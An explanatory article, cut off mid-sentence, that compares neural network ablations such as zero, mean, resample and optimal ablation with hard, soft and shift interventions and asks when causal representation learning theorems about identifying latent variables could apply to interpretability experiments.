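# Neural network ablations compared with hard, soft and shift interventions in causal representation learning

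## Ablations, causal interventions and identifiability

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. In an ablation, one of its standard experiments, a researcher overwrites part of the network's internal computation during a run and records how the output changes. Causal representation learning is a more mathematical field that studies when researchers can recover the hidden causes behind data such as photographs of a scene. Many of its theorems require data collected after an intervention, which changes one of those causes, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of change.

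An ablation is also an intervention, so the identifiability theorems might apply to it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that causal representation learning can specify which variables researchers can recover from a network's internals, and under what assumptions. They see a need for this because, in their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported.

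### Editing one forward pass

A neural network computes its output in stages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on the statistics of intervention experiments, writes a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, Y is the output, and the three functions are layers, whose weights stay fixed after training. A forward pass is one run through the equations on one input. H₁ and H₂ are activations, the numbers or vectors that the network computes during a forward pass. A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can edit: a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), a layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons).

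To ablate H₂ is to replace the middle equation. With a replacement value h, the run becomes

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = h,  Y = f₃(h)

The first layer still runs, and the third layer still applies the same function, but to a different number. The weights don't change, and the next run is normal unless the researcher repeats the edit. Joshi and colleagues write such a replacement as do(H₂ := h), using notation from causal inference.

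Suppose f₁ multiplies by 3, f₂ adds 1 and f₃ multiplies by 2. An input of 2 gives H₁ = 6, H₂ = 7 and Y = 14, and an input of 5 gives 15, 16 and 32. Setting H₂ to zero makes the output 0 for both inputs. This is a total ablation, because the replacement value does not depend on the current input. Halving H₂ instead gives outputs of 7 and 16. This is a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input. Replacing an activation with an average is also a total ablation, as is replacing it with a value copied from a run on an unrelated input, even though the copied value varies from run to run. Adding a vector or noise to an activation is a partial ablation, because the original value remains in the sum.

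"Total" describes the replacement value, not the size of the effect. Researchers often edit only one component. If H₂ has a thousand coordinates and the ablation overwrites one, the other 999 still carry information about X.

If ordinary inputs to the toy network lie between 1 and 5, H₂ lies between 4 and 16. This range is its support, the set of values it takes with positive probability (or, for continuous variables, positive probability density). Setting H₂ to zero therefore creates an off-distribution activation, one that ordinary inputs do not produce. Combinations of values can also be off-distribution. In an unedited run, H₂ always equals H₁ + 1, so if the researcher sets H₂ to 7 while the input is 5, the network holds the pair (15, 7). Both values occur in ordinary runs, but never together. The mismatch does not affect this network's output because no later component takes H₁ as direct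 input, but later layers of a language model commonly use the outputs of many earlier components together. Joshi and colleagues warn that an edit can change how the rest of the network processes a variable, in which case the measured effect partly reflects the editing procedure, such as where the replacement came from or how strongly the researcher applied it.

### Structural causal models

Causal inference describes a system by a structural causal model. Each variable z in the model has its own equation,

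z = f(parents of z, n)

where the parents are the variables that influence z directly and n is a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. The function f is the mechanism of z. The parents, their parents and so on upwards are its ancestors. What makes such a model causal is modularity: as Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, an intervention on one variable changes that variable's mechanism and leaves all the others alone.

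The three-equation network is already a model of this kind. Asiaee treats X as the outside input, H₁, H₂ and Y as the variables, and the layers as their mechanisms. The network has no internal noise, so the input and the edit determine every activation, and the only randomness comes from how they are chosen. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, also use a deterministic definition and derive the arrows from the mechanisms. A is a parent of B if changing A while holding everything else fixed can change the output of B's mechanism. By this test, H₁ is a parent of H₂ and H₂ is a parent of Y, but H₁ is not a parent of Y. Geiger and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, unlike those of the weather or an economy.

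*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every combination of values of the hidden variables has positive probability density. The successive layers H₁ and H₂ violate this assumption because the mechanisms have no noise, so H₁ determines H₂. Whole successive layers therefore cannot serve as the variables of that theory. Variables within one layer might, provided that the variety of inputs supplies the randomness that the mechanisms lack.

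### Hard, soft and shift interventions

An intervention replaces a mechanism. For example, a house's daily fuel use in winter might be F = 20 − T + n, where T is the outdoor temperature, the only parent of F, and n is noise. On a 10-degree day with n = 0, the house burns 10 units.

| Intervention | New equation for z | In the house | Dependence on parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-intervention | z = c | F = 8 in any weather | None |
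| Stochastic hard intervention | z = n′, a draw from a new distribution | A lottery sets F each day | None |
| Soft intervention | z = f′(parents, n′) | Insulation: F = (20 − T)/2 + n | Altered |
| Shift intervention | z = f(parents, n) + c | A water heater adds 3: F = 20 − T + n + 3 | As before |

The do-intervention and the stochastic version are both hard, or perfect, interventions because they cut the variable off from its parents. The shift is a special kind of soft intervention because it keeps the whole original mechanism.

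Varici and colleagues distinguish soft from hard interventions in terms of probabilities. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the factors p(z | parents of z), one for each variable z. A soft intervention on z replaces its factor with a different one, q(z | parents of z), while a hard intervention replaces it with q(z), which does not depend on the parents. Both leave the other factors unchanged.

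For linear models, a single equation can cover the whole range of interventions. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) write the variable after the intervention as a weighted sum of its parents plus s(ε + η), where ε is standard normal noise, s sets its scale and η moves its mean. Setting all the parents' weights to zero gives a perfect intervention. Keeping the weights and s unchanged and choosing a nonzero η gives a shift of sη.

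Authors define these terms differently. Geiger and colleagues let a soft intervention replace a mechanism with any function, including a constant, so every hard intervention is also soft. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) likewise rank soft, perfect and do-interventions from most to least general. Buchholz and colleagues instead call any intervention that is not perfect "imperfect" or "soft", so no intervention is both soft and perfect. The meaning of "hard" also varies. In the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), a hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while Varici and colleagues use the word for a random draw. To tell which ablations a theorem could cover, one therefore has to check its formula for the intervention rather than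 the name in its title. From here on, "soft" refers only to interventions that keep some dependence on the parents.

A soft intervention can be applied to a network's weights rather than its activations. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) gives the example of increasing the weights, which alters mechanisms without fixing any value. Halving a component's output during a run also changes that component's mechanism, from f to f′ = f/2, without changing the weights.

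Shifts also behave differently from constants when a researcher applies them twice. Setting F to 8 and then to 5 leaves F at 5, whereas two shifts of 3 add up to a shift of 6. Shifts belong to a broader class of operations that Geiger and colleagues call interventionals, which build a new mechanism from the old one. Geiger and colleagues show that the rule that the last edit overrides earlier ones can fail for this class.

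### Latent variables and why observation is not enough

In causal representation learning nobody sees z. In the set-up of Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, a random process draws z, and an unknown function g turns it into the observed data:

x = g(z)

The entries of z are latent variables and g is the mixing function. Ahuja and colleagues require g to be injective, meaning that different values of z never produce the same x, because otherwise no method could tell those values apart. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm under a fixed camera, where z holds the joint angles and x is the picture. An intervention changes the mechanism of one joint but does not move the camera. The researcher has one set of pictures from normal operation and further sets from interventions, and wants to recover the angles, the causal arrows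 between them and g. In the settings of Varici and of Buchholz, the researcher does not know which latent variable each intervention targeted and has no matched pairs of pictures from before and after it.

The latent variables are identifiable up to a class of changes if every model that fits the data agrees with the true one except for changes in that class. With data from normal operation alone, and no further assumptions, the class is enormous. Take any invertible function m and define new latent variables w = m(z). Then

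x = g(z) = g(m⁻¹(w))

so a model with latent variables w and mixing function g∘m⁻¹ yields the same x in every single sample. Moran and Aragam derive the failure from this one line. The same trick defeats an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses x into a code and the other rebuilds x from it. Ahuja and colleagues observe that an invertible map applied to the code, and undone before the rebuilding, leaves the reconstruction as good as it was. A coordinate that seems to stand for speech in one fit can therefore be a blend of speech and music in another fit of equal quality, to use an example from Joshi and colleagues.

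Earlier work on "disentanglement" tried to make the latent variables identifiable by requiring them to be statistically independent. Moran and Aragam explain that this is insufficient because some transformations mix the variables but keep them independent. If z consists of independent standard normal variables, so does any rotation of z. The same is true of a nonlinear map that rotates each point by an angle depending on its distance from the origin.

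Stronger assumptions can make the latent variables identifiable without interventions. If g is linear and the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, they are identifiable up to order and scale. This classical result fails if two of the variables are Gaussian. Ahuja and colleagues also prove identification for dependent variables, up to order, scale and an added constant, when g is a polynomial and the range of each latent variable does not depend on the values of the others. To apply such a result to a network, a researcher has to argue that the network's activations meet the assumptions.

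### A two-variable example

Let z₁ be standard normal and let it influence z₂:

z₂ = 0.8 z₁ + 0.6 e

with e standard normal and independent of z₁. The variance of z₂ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with z₁ is 0.8. The observed data are

x₁ = z₁ + z₂,  x₂ = z₁ − z₂

The variance of x₁ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the variance of x₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Their covariance is the variance of z₁ minus the variance of z₂, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means that x₁ and x₂ are independent. Each mixes both latent variables in equal parts, but anyone who has only x sees two independent factors, one strong and one weak, and could reasonably take them for the underlying causes.

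At least three wrong models reproduce these data exactly:

- Two independent standard normal variables u₁ and u₂, with x₁ = 1.90 u₁ and x₂ = 0.63 u₂ (the factors are the square roots of 3.6 and 0.4, rounded). There is no causal arrow, and no mixing either.
- The independent pair z₁ and e, with x₁ = 1.8 z₁ + 0.6 e and x₂ = 0.2 z₁ − 0.6 e. The arrow from z₁ to z₂ has moved into the mixing function. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, describe the same manoeuvre for z₂ = z₁ + n₂ and name it transitivity.
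- The original mixing function with the arrow reversed, so that z₂ is standard normal and z₁ = 0.8 z₂ + 0.6 e′.

The correct answer is z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, but the distribution of x does not determine it, so a larger sample would not help.

Interventions help with identifiability because a single mixing function has to account for all the datasets, and a remixing of the latent variables that fits data from normal operation will often fail to fit the interventional data. With too few interventions, different models can still fit all the data equally well. Squires and colleagues give an example with two latent variables, in which an intervention cuts the variance of one from 1 to 1/4. A model with an arrow between the latent variables and a model without one give the same variances and covariances for the observed variables, both before and after the intervention. In both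 models, the variance of the first observed variable falls from 20 to 8. They show that, in the worst case, identifying a linear model requires an intervention on every latent variable.

### How much a theorem can recover

Because z is unobserved, no data can determine the order of the latent variables or their units. Buchholz and colleagues note that recovery up to reordering and rescaling is therefore the best possible result in their setting. When both the causal model and g can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the best possible result is slightly weaker, with each recovered variable being an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of a single true variable. Varici and colleagues use the term "perfect" for both results.

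Weaker outcomes allow the estimate of one variable to depend on some of the other true variables as well. The table shows which true variables each estimate may depend on for a chain a → b → c, where a influences c only through b.

| Identifiable up to | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Estimate of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | a | b | c |
| Mixing with surrounding parents | a | b | b, c |
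| Mixing with ancestors | a | a, b | a, b, c |
| Blocks, here {a} and {b, c} | a | b, c | b, c |
| Any linear map | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

A surrounding parent of a variable is a parent that also points directly at each of that variable's children. Here b is a surrounding parent of c, which has no children, but a is not a surrounding parent of b, because no arrow runs from a to c. In the two-variable example, where the whole graph is z₁ → z₂, mixing with surrounding parents is the same as mixing with ancestors. In both cases, z₁ is recovered unmixed and z₂ is recovered with an unknown amount of z₁ in it.

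The rows are ordered only roughly by strength. Recovery up to ancestors keeps downstream variables out of the estimates of upstream ones. Recovery up to blocks does not do this within a block, but it completely excludes variables outside the block from the block's estimates. Recovery up to a linear map does not separate any variable from the others, but it rules out curved distortions such as the twist. In the two-variable example, it adds nothing for a researcher who already knows that g is linear and invertible, because x is already a linear map of z.

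How fully a researcher needs to recover the variables depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues propose that recovering them up to a linear map plus a constant is enough for classifying inputs into two groups, because groups that a flat boundary can separate remain separable after such a map. For steering, which pushes a network's behaviour towards a concept by editing its activations, they propose recovering blocks of variables, and for editing a single piece of stored knowledge, they propose recovering individual variables. They list as an open question which is the weakest form of recovery that suffices for reliable steering or knowledge editing in practice.

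## Which variable an ablation intervenes on

The type of an intervention depends on how it changes a given variable's equation. The code for an ablation specifies which numbers to overwrite, but not which variable the researcher is interested in. The same edit can be a do-intervention on one variable and a soft intervention on another.

### One edit, several types

Most language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads and adds to. Take a single number u in the stream and an attention head that reads u and writes back o = 0.5u. The stream then holds

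r = u + o = 1.5u

Zeroing the head sets o to 0 on every input, which is a do-intervention on o and leaves the stream with r = u. The edit subtracts an amount from r that depends on the input. It lowers r from 3 to 2 when u = 2, and from 9 to 6 when u = 6. The table shows how the intervention type changes with the variable and with what the head writes.

| Variable | Normal value | After zeroing the head | Type |
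|---|---|---|---|
| The head's output | 0.5u | 0 | Do-intervention |
| A stream coordinate that the head adds to | 1.5u | u | Soft |
| The same coordinate, if the head always writes 0.5 | u + 0.5 | u | Shift |
| A coordinate that only this head writes to | 0.5u | 0 | Do-intervention |
| A coordinate that the head never writes to | u | u | None |

The type of intervention also depends on which other variables the causal model contains. The table treats the head as part of the mechanism of r. If the model instead includes o as a separate variable, the equation r = u + o does not change, and r changes only because its parent o does. These classifications are inferences from applying the definitions to an invented head, not published results.

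### Components, directions and latent variables

The simplest choice of variable is the component itself. Joshi and colleagues write do(v = v′) for edits that set a target v to a specific value, such as zeroing, clamping or copying in an activation from another run. They use a separate, more general notation for modifications that do not fix the value, such as steering, scaling and further training. The target can be an input, an activation, a representation (the activation in new, possibly learned, coordinates) or the weights. When v is a component's output, the researcher can read and write it directly, so there is nothing to unmix. An identifiability theorem would not help, except perhaps in determining what the component encodes.

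Single neurons are often poor variables because, as Geiger and colleagues note, one neuron can take part in representing several concepts. Researchers therefore also edit directions. If v is a vector of length 1 and a is the activation vector, the activation's value along v is v·a, and the edit

a′ = a − (v·a)v + cv

sets that value to c. This is a do-intervention on v·a. Individual neurons, however, change by amounts that depend on v·a and so on the input.

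An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how far the two descriptions can differ. A small network computes the logical AND of two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its two hidden neurons hold the bits rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂,  y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Rotating the neurons back recovers the bits. Setting the first recovered bit to zero is a do-intervention in the rotated coordinates, but it is a soft intervention on the neurons because both still depend on x₂ afterwards.

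Zeroing the neuron y₁, by contrast, is a do-intervention on the neuron, but rotating back now gives 0.12x₁ − 0.32x₂ instead of x₁ and −0.32x₁ + 0.88x₂ instead of x₂. When both bits are 1, the recovered values are −0.20 and 0.56, neither of which is 0 or 1. Each recovered variable also depends on a bit that did not influence it before. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, follow the common convention that an intervention never creates new dependencies. By that convention, zeroing this neuron is not an intervention on the two bits, hard or soft.

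Hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels the earlier one. Geiger and colleagues use these two properties to decide which sets of variables are suitable for editing. They propose calling variables "modular features" if edits to them have both properties and an invertible change of coordinates gives access to them. A rotation is enough if each concept corresponds to a direction, but some concepts may need a nonlinear change.

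Naming one direction is therefore not always enough to specify which variable an edit changes. Suppose the network represents two concepts along unit vectors v and w with v·w = 0.5. Adding 2v to the activation raises its dot product with w by 1, but leaves its coefficient on w unchanged if the activation is written in a basis that includes both v and w. Whether the edit changes the second concept depends on which of these quantities the researcher uses to measure it, and the coefficient depends on every direction in the basis.

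Researchers often take coordinates from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Geiger and colleagues point out that this translation would be exact only if the autoencoder reconstructed the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Setting one of these numbers to a constant is therefore only approximately a hard intervention.

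The variable of interest may also be a latent variable z whose encoding nobody knows. The activations a then serve as the observed data, so a = g(z). The identifiability theorems address this case, but it is also where the type of an ablation is hardest to establish, because the researcher edits a and not z.

### How causal abstraction describes an ablation

Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, relates a network to a simpler causal model. For ablations, their simpler model has three variables: the input X, the output Y and a switch Z. Z is 0 if the component holds the value that the current input would normally give it, and 1 otherwise. When Z is 0, Y is the network's normal output. When Z is 1, Y is the damaged output that the researcher predicts, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs and normal captions for everything else. The simpler model describes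 the network exactly if the ablated network behaves as predicted on every input.

This model represents every ablation as the do-intervention Z = 1, whether the ablation inserts zeros, inserts an average or removes a direction. It therefore leaves out the differences between ablations, which the identifiability theorems depend on. Geiger and colleagues also stress that the model has no variable for the concept and its possible values. An ablation can therefore test whether a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

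A researcher has to represent the concept's values as patterns of activation. Geiger and colleagues do this for a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the relation within each pair, equal or unequal, is the same for both pairs. Four neurons together encode whether the shapes in the first pair are equal. Copying the activations of all four from a run on another input has the same effect as setting this truth value in the simple algorithm.

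The network's weights make all four neurons zero when the two shapes are equal, so zeroing all four would set the truth value to "equal" rather than remove the information. For an unequal pair, two of the four neurons are active. Zeroing only one of these would leave a pattern that no pair of shapes produces, so it would correspond to neither truth value.

Geiger and colleagues match a network's activation patterns to the simple model only if those patterns occur on some input, so values copied from real runs always have a counterpart in the simple model, while zeros, averages and added vectors may have none. They also allow researchers to define a matching directly on steering edits, but argue that this may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

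### Editing after the mixing

The theorems assume that an intervention changes z first and that g then produces the data. An ablation changes the activations after g has produced them, so the edited vector may not correspond to any z. Let two latent variables produce three activations:

a₁ = z₁,  a₂ = z₂,  a₃ = z₁ + z₂

Ordinary activations satisfy a₃ = a₁ + a₂. Zeroing a₁ gives (0, z₂, z₁ + z₂), which violates this equation unless z₁ = 0.

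The edit's effect on the latent variables now depends on the decoder. A decoder that reads z₁ and z₂ off the first two activations returns 0 and z₂, which looks like the do-intervention z₁ = 0. Another decoder, which finds the latent values whose activations lie closest to the edited vector, returns z₁/3 and z₂ + z₁/3. This looks like a change to both variables that still depends on the input. The two decoders agree on ordinary data, so such data cannot show which one is right. In the setting that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, the inverse of the mixing function is defined only for values that the mixing function can produce, and the theorems do not recover latent variables from any other values.

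If g can produce every possible activation vector, every edited vector corresponds to some z. This would be true of the rotated bits if they were continuous variables. But zeroing one neuron in that example changed both variables and made each depend on the other's input, so an edited vector can have a corresponding z even when the edit is not one of the interventions in the theorems.

Recording the activations downstream of the edit restores the right order, with the intervention before the mixing. Let z be the variables at the edited layer and x the activations a few layers later. The layers in between are then the mixing function. Their weights stay fixed, so the function is the same with and without the ablation, as the theorems require.

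This arrangement is inferred from the theorems' conditions, and it requires z to include everything at the edited layer that influences x. In a transformer, that usually means the whole stream, not just the edited head. The layers between z and x must also map different values of z to different values of x. Because these layers are nonlinear, theorems for linear mixing apply at best approximately. The edit may also make these layers compute in an unusual way. If the researcher can already read the components of z, there is nothing left to recover, but the known values can be used to check whether a recovery method works.

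### Edits that change several variables

Ablating a component that carries several latent variables affects all of them at once. Most theorems in causal representation learning assume that each intervention targets one variable. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*. The researcher also does not need to know which variables each intervention changes, or how many.

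Suppose that three ablations each change two of three latent variables:

| | Ablation A | Ablation B | Ablation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | Changed | – | Changed |
| z₂ | Changed | Changed | – |
| z₃ | – | Changed | Changed |

The joint density is a product of one factor per variable, so an intervention changes the log density by a sum of one term per changed variable. If we call these terms L₁, L₂ and L₃, the change is L₁ + L₂ for A, L₂ + L₃ for B and L₁ + L₃ for C. Adding A and C and subtracting B leaves 2L₁, twice the change from intervening on z₁ alone. Varici and colleagues work with the gradients of the log densities, which they can estimate from the observed data. They do not know the table of which variables each intervention changes, so they search for combinations that isolate single variables.

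The method requires the rows of the table, written as zeros and ones, to be linearly independent. It also requires linear mixing, at least as many observed dimensions as latent variables, positive density for every combination of latent values, and interventions that differ enough in their effects. Stochastic hard interventions then identify the variables up to reordering and rescaling if each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. Soft interventions identify them up to mixing with ancestors. These guarantees match the best known ones for single-variable interventions on general latent models with linear mixing.

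The paper's definition of an intervention requires every intervention that changes a variable to give it the same new mechanism, which may be the most restrictive condition for ablations. Otherwise the L₁ in A would differ from the L₁ in C, and the subtraction would fail. If two heads both contribute to z₁, zeroing either one leaves the other's contribution in place, so the two ablations generally give z₁ different mechanisms.

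Scale is another obstacle. In simulations with 100 random causal graphs per setting and 100,000 samples per dataset, the correlation between recovered and true variables under hard interventions averaged 0.98 with four latent variables and about 0.87 with eight. In the worst case, the computation the search requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a layer of a language model may encode thousands of them.

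Varici and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem for do-interventions on several variables at once. It requires 2 log₂ n interventions for n variables, with the logarithm rounded up, so 8 are enough for 16 variables. The interventions must be "strongly separating", meaning that for any two variables, some intervention changes the first but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first. Varici and colleagues prove that the same design is not sufficient if the interventions are stochastic. Setting a variable to a constant can therefore have different consequences from drawing its value at random, even though both are hard interventions.

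If two variables always change together, their rows in the table are identical, and no combination of datasets can separate them. Joshi and colleagues give an example from sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the method will not recover them separately.

A coarser result may still be possible. Varici and colleagues mention related work that uses soft interventions on a subset of variables to separate them from the variables not intervened on. This is the recovery up to blocks described in the previous section. By analogy, ablating a head that carries both sentiment and topic could at best identify the pair as a block, and would not justify attaching either label to a coordinate within it.

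### Correlation without arrows, and no noise

Two variables in the same layer often correlate because both depend on the prompt, although neither influences the other. Let s, e₁ and e₂ be independent standard normal features of the input, and let

z₁ = 0.89s + 0.45e₁,  z₂ = 0.89s + 0.45e₂

The correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier two-variable example with an arrow from z₁ to z₂, and ordinary data cannot distinguish the two cases, but an ablation can. If the researcher sets z₁ to 2, z₂ will average 1.6 in the model with the arrow. In the network, z₂ keeps the value it had on each input and still averages 0.

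If the arrow is reversed so that z₂ influences z₁, the model correctly predicts that editing z₁ has no effect on z₂, but wrongly predicts that editing z₂ will change z₁. Neither model is right about both ablations because both leave out s, a common cause of z₁ and z₂. Theorems that build the joint density from one factor per latent variable, given its parents, do not allow for an omitted common cause. The result by Ahuja and colleagues for dependent latent variables avoids this particular problem because its condition on the latent variables concerns only their ranges.

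Researchers can address this by adding s to the latent variables, but given the worst case that Squires and colleagues found, they might then have to intervene on s as well, for instance by changing the prompts. A hidden common cause can also mislead researchers who only observe the network. Joshi and colleagues explain that an activation may predict that a model will refuse a request only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both.

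A network has no noise, so in this example the prompt features e₁ and e₂ take its place. To use a theorem that assumes independent noise, the researcher has to argue that the variation in each variable that its parents don't explain is independent of the unexplained variation in the others. Whether it is depends on the choice of prompts. Continuous densities are also an idealisation, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and hence finitely many activation vectors.

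Because there is no noise, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation and compare each pair of activations. The theorems of Varici and Buchholz do not require such pairs, but a researcher who had them would see immediately that editing z₁ does not change z₂.

### More features than dimensions

Joshi and colleagues mention the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. If this is true, the mixing function may not be injective. For example, if three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, their unit vectors add up to zero, so an input on which all three features equal 1 produces the same activation as an input on which all three equal 0.

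If the features are never negative and at most one is active at a time, the activation reveals which one is active and how strongly, so the mixing is invertible. But this sparsity means that most combinations of values never occur, which violates the positive-density assumption in both papers by Varici and colleagues.

### Whether the edit acts as the assumed intervention

A researcher who recovered the latent variables perfectly could still make wrong predictions about new edits. Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish an action, which someone carries out, from an intervention, which is an operation in a causal model. To test the model, a researcher needs a rule for which actions count as which interventions.

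They illustrate the problem with an invented model of cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which vary independently and have equal variance. A score for heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In observational data, the score rises by an average of 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. A model that contains only total cholesterol and the score therefore predicts that raising total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5. But the average score rises by 2 if the added unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL.

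Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is circular to defend the model by saying that these actions were not proper interventions on total cholesterol. If an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts, no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data.

One option is to treat an action as an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the specified new distribution, regardless of what happens to the other variables. Under this rule, the correct latent model makes valid predictions if every possible action changes only one variable. If some action cannot be reduced to a change in a single variable, the model will make invalid predictions for some set of interventions. This can happen even if every dataset used to recover the variables came from a single-variable intervention. The model's validity therefore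 depends on all the actions to which people will apply it, including those nobody has tried yet.

A researcher can easily tell whether an edit intervenes on a component's output by checking that the component holds the intended value. For a latent variable, the researcher would have to state in advance which edits count as interventions on it, and then test them. By this argument, latent variables recovered from mean ablations won't necessarily support correct predictions about steering vectors, which may change several of those variables at once.

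### Provisional types

Geiger and colleagues list common ablations that replace activations with zeros, averages, random noise or values from other inputs. The table classifies these and some related edits by their effect on the component's output a, treating upstream activations as its parents. The type of intervention must be determined separately when the variable is a direction, a point in the residual stream or a latent variable.

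| Variant | New value | Provisional type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Do-intervention |
| Mean | The average of a over a dataset | Do-intervention |
| Resample | The value of a on a randomly chosen input | Stochastic hard |
| Mean over similar inputs | The average of a over inputs that resemble the current one | Soft |
| Scaling | λa, with λ other than 0 or 1 | Soft |
| Removing a direction | a − (v·a)v | Soft on a, do-intervention on v·a |
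| Added vector | a + cv | Shift |
| Added noise | a + ε, with ε random | Shift by a random amount |

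## Zero, mean and other constant replacements as do-interventions

A transformer has no value that means "component absent", so anyone who ablates a component has to choose a replacement, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. The simplest replacement is a constant, the same for every input. Four common ablations use a constant, and all four are do-interventions. Ahuja and colleagues prove what one can recover from do-intervention data, and their conditions suit neural networks better than most.

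### Four ways to choose the constant

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed roughly five to ten attention heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0 to 26.6.

Mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over a reference dataset. The dataset may be ordinary text or, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), altered versions of the prompts under study.

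Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component held at a, and the loss measures the difference between them. The optimal constant, a*, minimizes the expected loss. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They prove that no total ablation, which replaces the component with a value independent of the input, has a lower expected loss than a*. If that value is random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In their tests on GPT-2 small, the optimal constant gave a much lower loss than zero or the mean.

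The best constant is not always the mean. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half the inputs and 7 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares that value, so the network normally outputs 1 and 49.

| Ablation | Constant | Network's output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1,201 |
| Mean | 4 | 16 | 657 |
| Optimal | 5 | 25 | 576 |

The fourth ablation removes a direction v by setting v·a, the activation's value along v, to zero. The new activation is a − (v·a)v. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4) and (0, 5) becomes (−2.4, 1.8). Both neurons still vary with the input, but the new activation's value along v is 0 in both cases.

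*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a do-intervention on a network as replacing a variable's function with a constant function. By this description, zero ablation is do(A = 0), mean ablation is do(A = the mean), optimal ablation is do(A = a*), and removing a direction is do(v·a = 0). All four are the same type of intervention, but they differ in the variable they fix or the value they give it.

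### What depends on the value

The choice of constant can still strongly affect the network's behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference dataset and preserves what stays the same. They discuss a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. If the reference sentences share the same templates but use other names, the mean still carries the information that a name comes next, which zero ablation would remove. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for studies that include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation for studies only of how the network chooses between names.

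They also report that the original study of this task computed a separate mean for each position in the text. A mean that varies by position or template depends partly on the input, so it is not a single constant for the component. A later section covers it with the other partial replacements.

Zero and mean replacement sometimes have almost the same effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for solving school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

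Results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggest that zero and mean ablation have similar effects when average activations are close to zero. In five families of language models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance drops under the two ablations had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models were around 0.0001 or less, so both ablations replaced activations with nearly the same value. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

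### Polynomial mixing leaves only a linear map

An autoencoder's decoder can reconstruct the observations x perfectly even when the estimates ẑ are mixtures of the true latent variables z.

Theorem 1 of Ahuja and colleagues rules out all curved remixings if the mixing function g is a polynomial and the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. A case with one latent variable and quadratic mixing shows why. The observations are combinations of 1, z and z², and the decoder builds the same observations from 1, ẑ and ẑ². If there are enough different observations to solve for z and z², then both must be at most quadratic in ẑ. Suppose the remixing were curved, for example

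z = ẑ + 0.1ẑ²

Then z² = ẑ² + 0.2ẑ³ + 0.01ẑ⁴, which is not quadratic. The same contradiction arises for any nonzero coefficient on ẑ², so z must be a linear function of ẑ plus a constant. With several latent variables the result is

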